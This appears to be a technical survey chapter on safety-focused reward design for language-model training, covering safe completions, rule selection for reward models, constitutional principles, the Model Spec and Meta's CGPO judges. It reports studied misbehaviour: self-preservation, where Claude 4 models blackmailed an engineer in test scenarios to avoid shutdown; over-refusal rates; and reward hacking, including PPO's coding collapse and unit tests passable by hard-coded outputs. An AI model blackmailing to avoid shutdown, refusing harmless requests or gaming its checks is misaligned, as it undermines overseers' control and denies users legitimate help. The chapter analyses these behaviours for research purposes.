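The following example applies this formula to the pyrotechnics question, using invented scores and a simplified refusal reward. That reward is 1 for a complete answer to a request marked safe or a refusal of a request marked unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Refusal reward if marked safe | Refusal reward if marked unsafe | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
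| Full figures and parts list | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Safety standards and general guidance, no figures | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The refusal reward never favors general guidance, however the classifier marks the request. It trains the model to guess the mark from the wording and then either comply fully or refuse, much as o3 did. The product of the two scores favors general guidance by a wide margin, and does so for both wordings as long as each score stays about the same from one wording to the other.

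Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores also means that a response with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. Under OpenAI's earlier reward, which added scores instead, a fraudulent email could make up for being unsafe if it was polished enough.

When safety scores fall between 0 and 1, greater helpfulness can still make up for lower safety. In the example, the full parts list gets a higher reward than the general guidance once its safety score passes 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If the judge mistakes the list for a borderline case and gives it 0.7, its reward is 0.63 and the policy learns to provide it. The more useful a dangerous answer is to the person asking, the smaller the judge error needed to give it the highest reward.

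The new reward is also harder to inspect than the 21 propositions of Mu and colleagues. It uses a single safety score for a whole content policy, and the score alone doesn't show which clause lowered it.

### Safe completions against refusal training

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues tested two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which is newer and more capable, so safety training explains only part of any difference. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times per prompt. A reasoning model graded the answers as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

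In the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small loss on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious prompts. Much of the gain on malicious prompts follows from the rating scale. A bare refusal scores 1 by definition, a refusal that adds safety education scores 2, and one that offers concrete alternatives can score 3. A model that learns to add such material will score higher whether or not the user wants it.

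The human evaluation is stronger evidence. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, three to five outside reviewers compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The reviewers also didn't see OpenAI's content policy, so they could object to harms it had missed.

| Human evaluation (percent) | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled models: rated safe | 87 | 90 |
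| Controlled models: more helpful of the two | 30 | 53 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated safe | 85 | 90 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: more helpful of the two | 32 | 56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Yuan and colleagues describe the controlled models as equally safe overall, but the share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third between them, and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

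The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. The controlled models showed a similar shift. The graded safety score should have this effect because it penalizes a full recipe more than a stray detail, while a simple refusal reward penalizes both equally.

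None of this is strong evidence about determined attackers. Yuan and colleagues describe people who start from a respectable pretext, such as coursework, and move step by step toward materials and quantities. A sample of everyday ChatGPT prompts probably contains few prompts from such people. Some later work also keeps the boundary between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, tries to make refusals more useful by including explanations and constructive alternatives.

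### Which rules apply to which prompt

Safe completions still depend on putting each prompt in the right category, since every category has its own content policy. When the list of rules is long, choosing the relevant ones becomes a separate problem. If a user asks how to get into someone else's email account, a judge can tell which of two answers does more to help with a cybercrime, but a rule about cruelty to animals applies to neither answer. If the judge must score them on that rule anyway, any difference between the scores is noise.

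In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) compare judging answers by irrelevant rules to applying traffic law in a cybercrime trial. Suppose 5 of 100 rules are relevant to a prompt and each favors the better answer by 0.2, while the other 95 favor neither answer. Each rule's score also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging all 100 rules reduces the difference between the answers to 0.01, which is also the standard deviation of the averaged error, so the worse answer scores higher about 16 percent of the time. With only the five relevant rules, the worse answer almost never scores higher.

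Using the same few rules for every prompt avoids the noise but misses many harms. Li and colleagues instead choose five rules for each prompt $x$ and pair of answers $y_A$ and $y_B$. They take the rules $u_i$ with the highest values of

$$|\psi_i(x,y_A) - \psi_i(x,y_B)| + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sim}(x,u_i),$$

where $\psi_i$ is an answer's score under rule $i$. The first term favors rules that separate the two answers, because a rule that both satisfy equally well cannot help to rank them. The second measures how close the rule is in meaning to the prompt, and $\gamma$ sets how much that counts.

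Li and colleagues offer a proof that choosing the largest gaps makes the rules' verdicts as informative as possible about the true preference. In practice, this works only if large gaps reflect real differences. In the calculation above, about four of the 95 irrelevant rules would show a gap above 0.2 by chance, and a search for large gaps would select them, so the relevance term is essential.

GPT-4 wrote 400 safety rules, and the researchers kept a pool of the 100 that overlapped least. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored answers to about 5,000 prompts on all 100 rules. From those scores, the researchers worked out the best five rules for each of 63,000 pairs of answers and trained a small model to predict those five. This selector then picked rules for 1,000 new pairs. The large Llama model scored both answers on the chosen rules, and the answer with the higher average counted as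 preferred. The researchers used these labels to further train an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. The rules therefore affect the policy only through the reward model's learned score, a step that Mu and colleagues had removed.

The researchers tested the result on the safety part of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The table shows overall accuracy and accuracy on two of the five subsets.

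| Source of the training labels | Questions to refuse (percent) | Safe prompts to answer (percent) | Overall safety (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.2 | 96.4 | 92.7 |
| The same five rules for every pair | 77.2 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Five random rules for each pair | 79.9 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| All 100 rules | 81.6 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| Five rules chosen by GPT-4 | 75.7 | 96.4 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4's overall preference, without rules | 79.4 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
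| Five rules chosen by the selector | 91.2 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

The selector scored highest, but its gain was uneven. Of the benchmark's 740 comparisons, the new reward model got 18 more right than the model it started from. It got 19 more right on questions that should be refused and 8 fewer on safe prompts, with small gains elsewhere. It preferred refusals more often, including some it should not have preferred, possibly because the pool contained only safety rules.

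The same thing happened when Li and colleagues relabeled 5,000 human comparisons. Compared with the original human labels, their labels raised the reward model's overall score from 91.2 to 93.7 percent but lowered its accuracy on safe prompts from 94.0 to 89.6. A policy trained against such a reward model could easily learn to over-refuse. Li and colleagues also trained two small Llama models with PPO, and the models' average SafetyBench scores rose from 54.2 to 56.8 and from 76.7 to 77.4. However, SafetyBench covers subjects such as illegal activity and privacy and has no category for over-refusal.

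The full list of 100 rules came second, so irrelevant rules hurt the results less here than you would expect from the argument for selection. Rules chosen by GPT-4, which were presumably relevant, did no better than a fixed set. Most of these differences amount to only a few comparisons, though. A larger limitation is that a selector can only choose from the rules in its pool, so if nobody wrote a rule for the harm in question, it will pick the five closest rules even though none of them covers it.

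### Specific rules and general principles

A general principle can cover cases that nobody listed. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested how far this goes by using Constitutional AI's AI feedback with a single written principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The largest dialogue models could generalize from this principle, becoming harmless assistants that expressed no interest in goals such as power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

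*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal reading of this work, warns that when a principle is as general as "good for humanity," a model fills in its meaning from its training data. The model may then favor whichever views are most common there, and developers may not notice before they release it. Mu and colleagues had earlier made a similar criticism of broad principles in rewards.

More recent evidence favors teaching the reasons behind good behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. When researchers placed Claude 4 models in fictional scenarios where they could use software tools, the models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

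The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant declined the unethical option, but its rate of misbehavior on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Selecting the transcripts with Anthropic's learned preference model reduced misbehavior even less, probably because that model was a poor guide to good behavior in such unfamiliar situations. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 percent.

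This success did not carry over to separate automated audits for misbehavior in other situations. A dataset much less like the test did better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice consistent with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the test result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did best on the audits. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer against the relevant part of the constitution, misbehavior on the test was 19 percent.

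Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show that a reward based on broad principles would beat one based on specific rules. Kutasov and colleagues list making rewards consistent with the constitution as an open problem. But the experiments do show that training on examples of a known failure can improve the score on that failure without fixing the wider problem, and the developer then loses a test that could have detected it. Variety seems to help in reinforcement learning too. When the researchers added tool descriptions to chat exercises, behavior on the scenarios improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

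### Judgment and rules in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has also put more weight on general values. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed style guidance and is exploring new ways to train models on the values.

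The revision limits how far this judgment should go. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users didn't anticipate, but that a model that privately decides what people "really" want undermines their agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that firm limits remain and that most other rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

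Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the new document is close to the old one in practice. Mowshowitz sees the five values as still being rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict. If that's true, it is a serious fault, because a rule's meaning depends most on borderline cases.

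Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had made the case for explicit rules. It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but cannot settle which values should take priority when they conflict. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no text to debate or amend. Rules also make behavior more predictable when a model knows little about the user's circumstances, since similar prompts get similar treatment. The essay accepts that explicit rules cannot cover everything important about behavior, and that some rules become unnecessary. For instance, earlier models had to be told to show their work on calculations, while newer ones learn to do so through reinforcement learning.

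Written rules also allow an audit. OpenAI built test scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. Some of the improvement over older models was expected, because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. An auditor can still trace a failure to a particular statement and ask whether the model or the statement is at fault, which is much harder with a value such as care.

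OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the desired behavior without specifying a reward or other training method. The company also acknowledges that training can lag behind changes to the text. When a judge applies written rules during training, however, an edited rule can take effect in the next run, whereas a reward model would first need new comparisons that reflect the change.

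## Meta's mixture of judges

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) at Meta describe Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a method in which a response earns reward only if it passes every judge, rather than having the judges' verdicts added to its score. They call the set of judges a mixture of judges.

The method trains one model on several kinds of task at once, from casual chat to programming. Developers usually do this by adding up the scores of several reward models, using weights they tune by hand. Xu and colleagues argue that the sum loses information when the tasks' goals conflict. They also say that reward models fail in different ways on different tasks, so each task needs its own safeguards.

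Xu and colleagues' own reward model made some simple mistakes. For a problem whose answer is −15, it gave 4.75 points to a solution that lost the minus sign and 4.59 to the correct one. A script that compares the final answer with the known solution would not make this mistake. Another task was to write a Python function that recognizes perfect cubes. The reward model gave 1.8 points to a function that looks the number up in a list full of errors (it has 2,163 where 13 cubed is 2,197), and only 0.96 to a function that Xu and colleagues label as high quality. The second function is also wrong, because it takes an integer square root instead of a cube root. It accepts 0, 1 and 8 but rejects 27, so a single unit test with 27 would have exposed the error.

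### Reward only for answers that pass

CGPO starts from a constrained optimization problem:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big((x,y)\in\Sigma\big) = 1 \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathrm{KL}_{\max}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the set of prompt-and-answer pairs that pass every judge. The policy should maximize reward while satisfying every constraint on every answer and staying within a fixed distance of the reference model. Many methods for such problems use Lagrange multipliers, which penalize violations by an adjustable amount. CGPO instead separates the answers that pass from those that don't.

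Developers first sort the prompts by task. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch from one task.
2. That task's judges check every answer, and each judge returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a violation.
3. An answer counts as violating if any judge returns 0.
4. An optimizer uses the verdicts and the reward model's scores to compute an update for the task.
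5. After all the tasks have had their turn, a weighted sum of their updates changes the policy.

The reward model's raw scores need an adjustment before they can serve as rewards. A reward model learns to compare answers to the same prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt may mean something different from a score of 3 on another. CGPO therefore compares each answer $y$ with a baseline answer $\bar y$ to the same prompt:

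$$R_{\text{calib}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the calibrated reward estimates the probability that the new answer is better than the baseline. The baseline can be a good answer from the training data or one that the reference model generated before reinforcement learning began. Because this reward always lies between 0 and 1, one answer with an extreme raw score cannot dominate an update.

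The constraints then act as a gate on this reward:

$$R_{\text{cr}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{calib}}(x,y) & \text{if every judge passes the answer,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The polished phishing email could outscore a refusal under OpenAI's sum, but under the gated reward it gets 0 if a safety judge flags it as a violation, while any refusal that passes gets a positive reward. More generally, if a prompt has at least one passing answer, the best strategy under the gated reward is to give one, so Xu and colleagues can maximize that reward instead of solving the original constrained problem.

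The KL limit works in a similar way. CGPO multiplies the gated reward by

$$\max\left\{1 - \frac{\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}},\ 0\right\}.$$

An answer halfway to the drift limit keeps half its reward, and an answer at or past the limit gets none. Under the usual KL penalty, however, a high enough reward can offset any amount of drift.

### Three optimizers on the same four answers

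Xu and colleagues tested three ways of using these rewards to update the model. Calibrated regularized policy gradient (CRPG) is the closest to PPO and GRPO. It subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and makes answers more or less likely in proportion to the difference.

Constrained online direct preference optimization (CODPO) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without scoring new ones during training. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimizes

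$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

CODPO builds new preference pairs from the policy's current answers. The preferred answer is the one with the highest reward-model score that meets the constraints, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one that violates a constraint. If no answer violates a constraint, the lowest-scoring answer is rejected. DPO can lower the probability of both answers as long as the gap between them widens, so CODPO adds a term that raises the probability of the preferred answer.

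The third optimizer, calibrated regularized reward ranking fine-tuning (CRRAFT), discards every answer that violates a constraint or drifts too far from the reference model. It then fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring remaining answer as if it were a human demonstration, weighting that answer by its calibrated reward.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1 points relative to the baseline. The first two violate a constraint. The table leaves out the KL factor and treats the four answers as the whole batch.

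| Gap over baseline | Verdict | Calibrated reward | Gated reward | CRPG advantage | CODPO | CRRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | violates | 0.88 | 0 | −0.19 | not used | discarded |
| +1 | violates | 0.73 | 0 | −0.19 | rejected answer | discarded |
| 0 | passes | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.31 | preferred answer | kept, weight 0.50 |
| −1 | passes | 0.27 | 0.27 | +0.08 | not used | not used |

The gated rewards average 0.19, and subtracting this from each gives the CRPG advantages. Without the judges, the average would be 0.60 and the advantages +0.29, +0.14, −0.10 and −0.33. The gate therefore reverses the direction of training for all four answers. CRPG reinforces the last answer, although the reward model scores it as worse than the baseline, because half of the group broke the rules and lowered the average.

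In this example, the answer with a gap of +2 breaks a rule but gets the highest score from the reward model, so the reward pushes the policy toward it most strongly. Oddly, CODPO never trains directly against this answer, because it uses the lowest-scoring violation as its rejected answer. CRRAFT doesn't train against any violation and can only make violations rarer by making good answers more common.

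Passing the judges also doesn't guarantee that an answer becomes more likely. If the last answer had a gap of −3, its reward would be 0.05, and the group's average would fall to 0.14. CRPG would then make this answer less likely because its reward is 0.09 below the average, even though it satisfies every constraint. On a math problem, the policy could learn to avoid a correct solution because the reward model gives its writing style a low score. The reward model no longer determines whether a wrong answer gets a reward, but it still has a lot of influence over which right answers the policy learns to produce.

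### Prompts on which every answer fails

If all four answers violate a constraint, every reward is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group, just as in GRPO. This is true even if one answer is a calculation with a single mistake at the end and the others are nonsense.

As written in the paper, CRPG subtracts the average over all the answers in the batch, not a separate average for each prompt. If this failed group shares a batch with the four answers in the table, the average over the eight answers is about 0.10, so each failed answer gets an advantage of −0.10. The policy becomes slightly less likely to repeat those four failed answers, but the update contains no information about what would have passed. If the policy can never pass on that prompt, these updates cancel out on average over many samples.

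The other two optimizers handle the case explicitly. CODPO skips the prompt. CRRAFT uses the baseline answer if it satisfies the constraints and otherwise skips the prompt too. This fallback is useful because a good demonstration can contain something the policy wouldn't have produced by sampling.

Xu and colleagues reduced the problem in two other ways. First, they sampled more answers per prompt for mathematics, coding and instruction following. If the policy passes 5 percent of the time, about 19 percent of four-answer groups include a passing answer, compared with 56 percent of 16-answer groups. Second, they filtered the instruction-following prompts. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 30,000 prompts and two Llama models answer them, then kept only the 11,668 prompts that drew both passing and failing answers.

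### Five tasks and their judges

The experiments covered five tasks, each with its own prompts, one of three reward models and a selection of judges.

| Task | Prompts | Reward model | Judge used only for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | UltraChat, LMSys-55k, XSTest, TriviaQA, ARC | Helpfulness | Factuality, on TriviaQA and ARC prompts |
| Instruction following | Synthetic prompts with checkable instructions | Helpfulness | Instruction following |
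| Mathematics and coding | MATH, GSM8K, Aqua, APPS | Helpfulness | Final answers and unit tests |
| Engagement | LMSys-1M | Engagement | None |
| Harmful intent | Prompts from the safety preference data | Safety | Safety |

A false-refusal judge and a style judge each apply to two tasks. The false-refusal judge is one of the general-chat judges. Xu and colleagues don't explain what the style judge checks.

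The judges for mathematics, coding and instruction following are scripts. The math script extracts the answer from the final sentence and compares it with the known solution. The coding script extracts the program and runs it against unit tests stored with the prompt. The instruction-following script uses string matching to check requirements such as a set number of paragraphs, a forbidden word or an answer entirely in capital letters. Xu and colleagues say this script covers more than 30 types of instruction.

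These scripts can reject good answers. If a correct solution doesn't end in the requested format, the script can't find the answer and marks the solution as a violation. Xu and colleagues accept this and suggest that it also teaches the policy to follow instructions. The scripts can also pass bad answers. One sample coding prompt has three unit tests, which a program could pass by hard-coding the three expected outputs. A math solution with faulty reasoning passes if its final answer is correct.

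The other three judges described are language models. Each reads a filled-in template, assigns probabilities to two possible verdicts, such as "True" and "False", and returns the more probable one. Mu and colleagues kept such probabilities as fractions, but here a judge removes the whole reward if it assigns a violation a probability of 51 percent and none of it at 49 percent.

The factuality judge is an untuned Llama 3.0 model with 70 billion parameters. It receives the question, a verified reference answer and the policy's answer. Because it needs a reference, it runs only on the TriviaQA and ARC questions and not on ordinary conversations, which have no reference answers. Xu and colleagues describe it as finding claims that contradict verified facts, but it is prompted to check only whether the answer contains the information in the reference. One sample question is who was president when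 the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. An answer that names Harry S. Truman but gets the year wrong meets the criterion as written.

The false-refusal judge is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to recognize refusals. It receives only the answer, without the prompt, so it can't distinguish a needless refusal from a justified one. The method makes that distinction by sorting the prompts. If a harmful request ends up among the general-chat prompts, a refusal gets no reward, while a detailed answer can get a high helpfulness score. Some of those prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, which may well include such requests.

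For safety, Xu and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which checks answers to harmful prompts against written safety categories.

Applying only the relevant judges means the gate wrongly rejects fewer good answers. If all seven constraints (counting math and code separately) applied to every answer, and each judge wrongly failed 5 percent of good answers independently of the others, about 30 percent of good answers would receive no reward. With two judges, about 10 percent would.

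CGPO can also use different training settings for each task. In mathematics, where the judges are precise, it allows more drift from the reference model and samples more answers. In general chat, where the judges are less reliable, it keeps the policy closer to the reference model. This seems sensible, but it weakens the claim that the method needs little tuning, because developers must choose a KL limit, a number of samples, a batch size and an update weight for every task, even though they no longer have to weigh reward models against one another.

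### Results with Llama 3.0 70B

All the runs started from the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.0. Xu and colleagues followed supervised fine-tuning with 3,000 steps of DPO as a warm-up. The three versions of CGPO and a PPO baseline then each trained for 600 steps. PPO used the same prompts but no judges, and a single reward model trained on all the preference data combined. A second baseline continued DPO to 14,000 steps.

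| Measure | Warm-up | PPO | DPO | CRPG | CODPO | CRRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (percent) | 13.3 | 24.8 | 16.3 | 25.9 | 18.1 | 43.2 |
| Arena-Hard (percent) | 18.8 | 24.3 | 18.3 | 31.2 | 16.8 | 36.8 |
| IFEval | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| MATH | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| MBPP, zero-shot | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
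| MBPP, four-shot | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| HumanEval, zero-shot | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| HumanEval, four-shot | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Engagement | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Safety violations (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| False refusals (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

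AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure the quality of general answers by having a language model choose the better of two. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a script can check. MATH and GSM8K test mathematics, and MBPP and HumanEval test programming.

CRPG did best on mathematics and coding, and CRRAFT did best on general answers, by a wide margin. CRRAFT fell behind PPO on engagement and on four-shot MBPP, and CRPG had the most safety violations of any model in the table, so the table doesn't support Xu and colleagues' claim that both clearly beat DPO and PPO on every benchmark. CODPO's results were mostly weak, and it scored below even the warm-up model on IFEval and Arena-Hard. CGPO allows a different optimizer for each task, but each of these runs used one optimizer throughout, so they don't show whether a single model could combine CRPG's coding with CRRAFT's chat.

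The engagement score deserves little weight. Meta trained a predictor on a million responses from a social media chatbot, each labeled for whether the user approved. It then used the predictor both to choose the better and worse answers for training the engagement reward model and to compute the final scores, so a policy that learned to exploit the predictor would appear to succeed. Engagement is also the only task without its own judge, so its score provides little evidence that judges improve on a learned preference.

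### PPO's coding collapse

PPO's zero-shot coding scores fell to nearly zero, with 0.002 on MBPP and 0.006 on HumanEval (one problem out of 164). CRPG scored 0.63 on MBPP and 0.76 on HumanEval.

To test whether the judges made the difference, Xu and colleagues reran CRPG without any of them and changed nothing else. After about 180 steps, its zero-shot coding scores fell sharply, much as PPO's had. This run still had separate reward models, calibrated rewards and a limit on drift, so it was the judges that had prevented the collapse in the original run.

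The policy could still program, though. A zero-shot prompt contains only the problem, while a four-shot prompt also includes four solved examples. With those examples, the PPO model scored 0.62 on MBPP, the same as CRPG. If it had lost programming ability, both its scores would have fallen. The zero-shot drop more likely came from the form of the answers. Perhaps the PPO model wrapped its code in a way that the test program couldn't parse, or described the solution instead of writing the code, and the four examples showed it what to produce.

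Earlier scores support this explanation. Before any reinforcement learning, the warm-up model scored 0.15 on zero-shot HumanEval but 0.70 on the four-shot version. Further DPO raised the zero-shot score to 0.59 and left the four-shot score unchanged. Reinforcement learning with the coding judge would fix a format problem quickly, because a solution the judge can't extract gets no reward. Xu and colleagues don't print any of the failed answers, so this remains an inference.

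They call the collapse severe reward hacking. The term fits, because code that nobody can run is useless to someone who asked for a program, and the reward model evidently did not penalize it enough. But the jump from 0.002 to 0.63 exaggerates how much the judges improved the policy's programming. On the four-shot tests, CRPG ties with PPO on MBPP and leads on HumanEval by 0.05, or about eight problems. Still, the run without judges also gained less on both mathematics tests and on four-shot coding, so checking for correctness probably taught the policy some skill as well as the right format.

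Even with all the judges in place, scores for mathematics, four-shot coding and helpfulness declined late in training when Xu and colleagues started CRPG from the model with 14,000 steps of DPO. Judges can only select among the answers that the policy writes, and Xu and colleagues suggest that so much DPO had left the policy with too little variety to explore.

### Comparing a gate with a weighted sum

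CGPO's judges also had access to the solutions to the math problems and the unit tests for the code, while PPO had only its reward model's scores. A closer comparison would have added the judges' verdicts to PPO's reward. Without that comparison, the results show that checking correctness helps, but not that using the verdicts as a gate works better than adding them to the reward.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA made a comparison of this kind in *GDPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems with two rewards, one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, and when they simply added the two rewards, the model quickly learned to be brief, with some loss of correctness. Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit.

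They then gave the easier reward, a point for brevity, only to answers that were also correct. The table shows the results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Training | AIME accuracy (percent) | Over the length limit (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, plain sum | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7 | 12.3 |

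The gate shifted the model's balance between accuracy and length, which moderate changes in weight had not done. It improved accuracy on AIME under both algorithms but also led to more long answers. With GRPO, accuracy fell by about a point on three of the four other benchmarks and stayed the same on the fourth. With GDPO, a variant of GRPO that Liu and colleagues designed for training with several rewards, accuracy rose on two of those benchmarks, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on the last.

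The difference comes from how the algorithms scale rewards. Suppose a group has one wrong answer, which earns 0 points, and one correct answer, which earns 1 point if it is long and 2 if it is short. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which doubles when the reward doubles, so the correct answer gets the same advantage either way. GDPO scales each reward separately before adding them, so the short correct answer gets twice the advantage of the long one. Developers who add a gate should therefore also check that the optimizer preserves the distinctions the gate creates.

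Both gates prioritize correctness, but NVIDIA's always gives a correct answer a separate point for being correct, while Meta's gives it only the reward model's score.

### Evidence about the language-model judges

Xu and colleagues removed all the judges together in the run without judges, but they report its scores only on MATH, GSM8K, MBPP and HumanEval. The judges for mathematics and coding are scripts with known answers. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about the language models that judged factuality, refusals and safety, and these were the judges supposed to extend the method to tasks without a simple check.

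The main results offer some indirect evidence, which is mixed. CRPG trained with a factuality judge but scored 0.64 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.65 for PPO. It scored 0.92 on ARC, compared with 0.90 for PPO, but ARC questions were among the few prompts on which the factuality judge ran. CRPG also had judges for false refusals and safety violations, and it had fewer false refusals than PPO but more safety violations.

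*VerIF* (2025) later tested the two kinds of judge separately in instruction following. Its reward uses scripts to check some requirements and a reasoning model to check others. A model trained with the full reward scored 84.5 percent on IFEval, compared with 81.7 and 76.2 percent for two versions without the scripts and 74.7 percent for one without the language model. On CFBench, another test of whether models meet constraints, removing the language model lowered the score from 72 to 59 percent, while removing the scripts changed it by no more than two points. A language-model judge can therefore contribute a lot, at least when the criteria come from the user's own instructions. The choice of judge also affected the IFEval score, which was 76.9 percent with a larger model that doesn't reason before answering.

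Judges that reason take a lot of compute, however. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on language-model judges' scores and found that the judges could be fooled. Hosting those judges took as many GPU nodes as training the policies. Meta's judges read each answer and give a one-word verdict, which takes much less compute but doesn't let them work through difficult cases.

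Xu and colleagues' gain on IFEval, from 0.81 with PPO to 0.83 with CRPG, is weak evidence of a general ability to follow instructions. They modeled their training prompts on IFEval, so the policy practiced many of the instruction types in the test, with a script that checked them in much the same way. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduces a benchmark of unfamiliar instructions and reports that most models overfit to a small set of checkable ones. VerIF's policy did improve on most types of instruction that its training had not covered, but it improved most on the types it had practiced.

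### Fewer refusals and more violations

Xu and colleagues measured safety with two sets of prompts. The first contains adversarial requests that people wrote to draw out unsafe answers, and the second contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill the lights". They used classifiers trained for the purpose to count unsafe answers on the first set and refusals on the second.

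CRPG wrongly refused 4% of harmless questions, compared with 16% for the model after warm-up and 12% for PPO. It gave unsafe answers to 5% of adversarial requests, compared with 3% for the other two. Many developers might accept that tradeoff for an ordinary chatbot, but probably not for requests about weapons. The averages don't show which categories of harm became worse.

The three optimizers used the same prompts, reward models and judges but produced very different results. CODPO had the lowest violation rate, at 0.01, but refused 24 percent of the harmless questions. CRRAFT matched PPO's rate of false refusals with slightly fewer violations. The optimizer, or the settings Xu and colleagues chose for it, evidently affected how cautious the policy became at least as much as the written constraints did.

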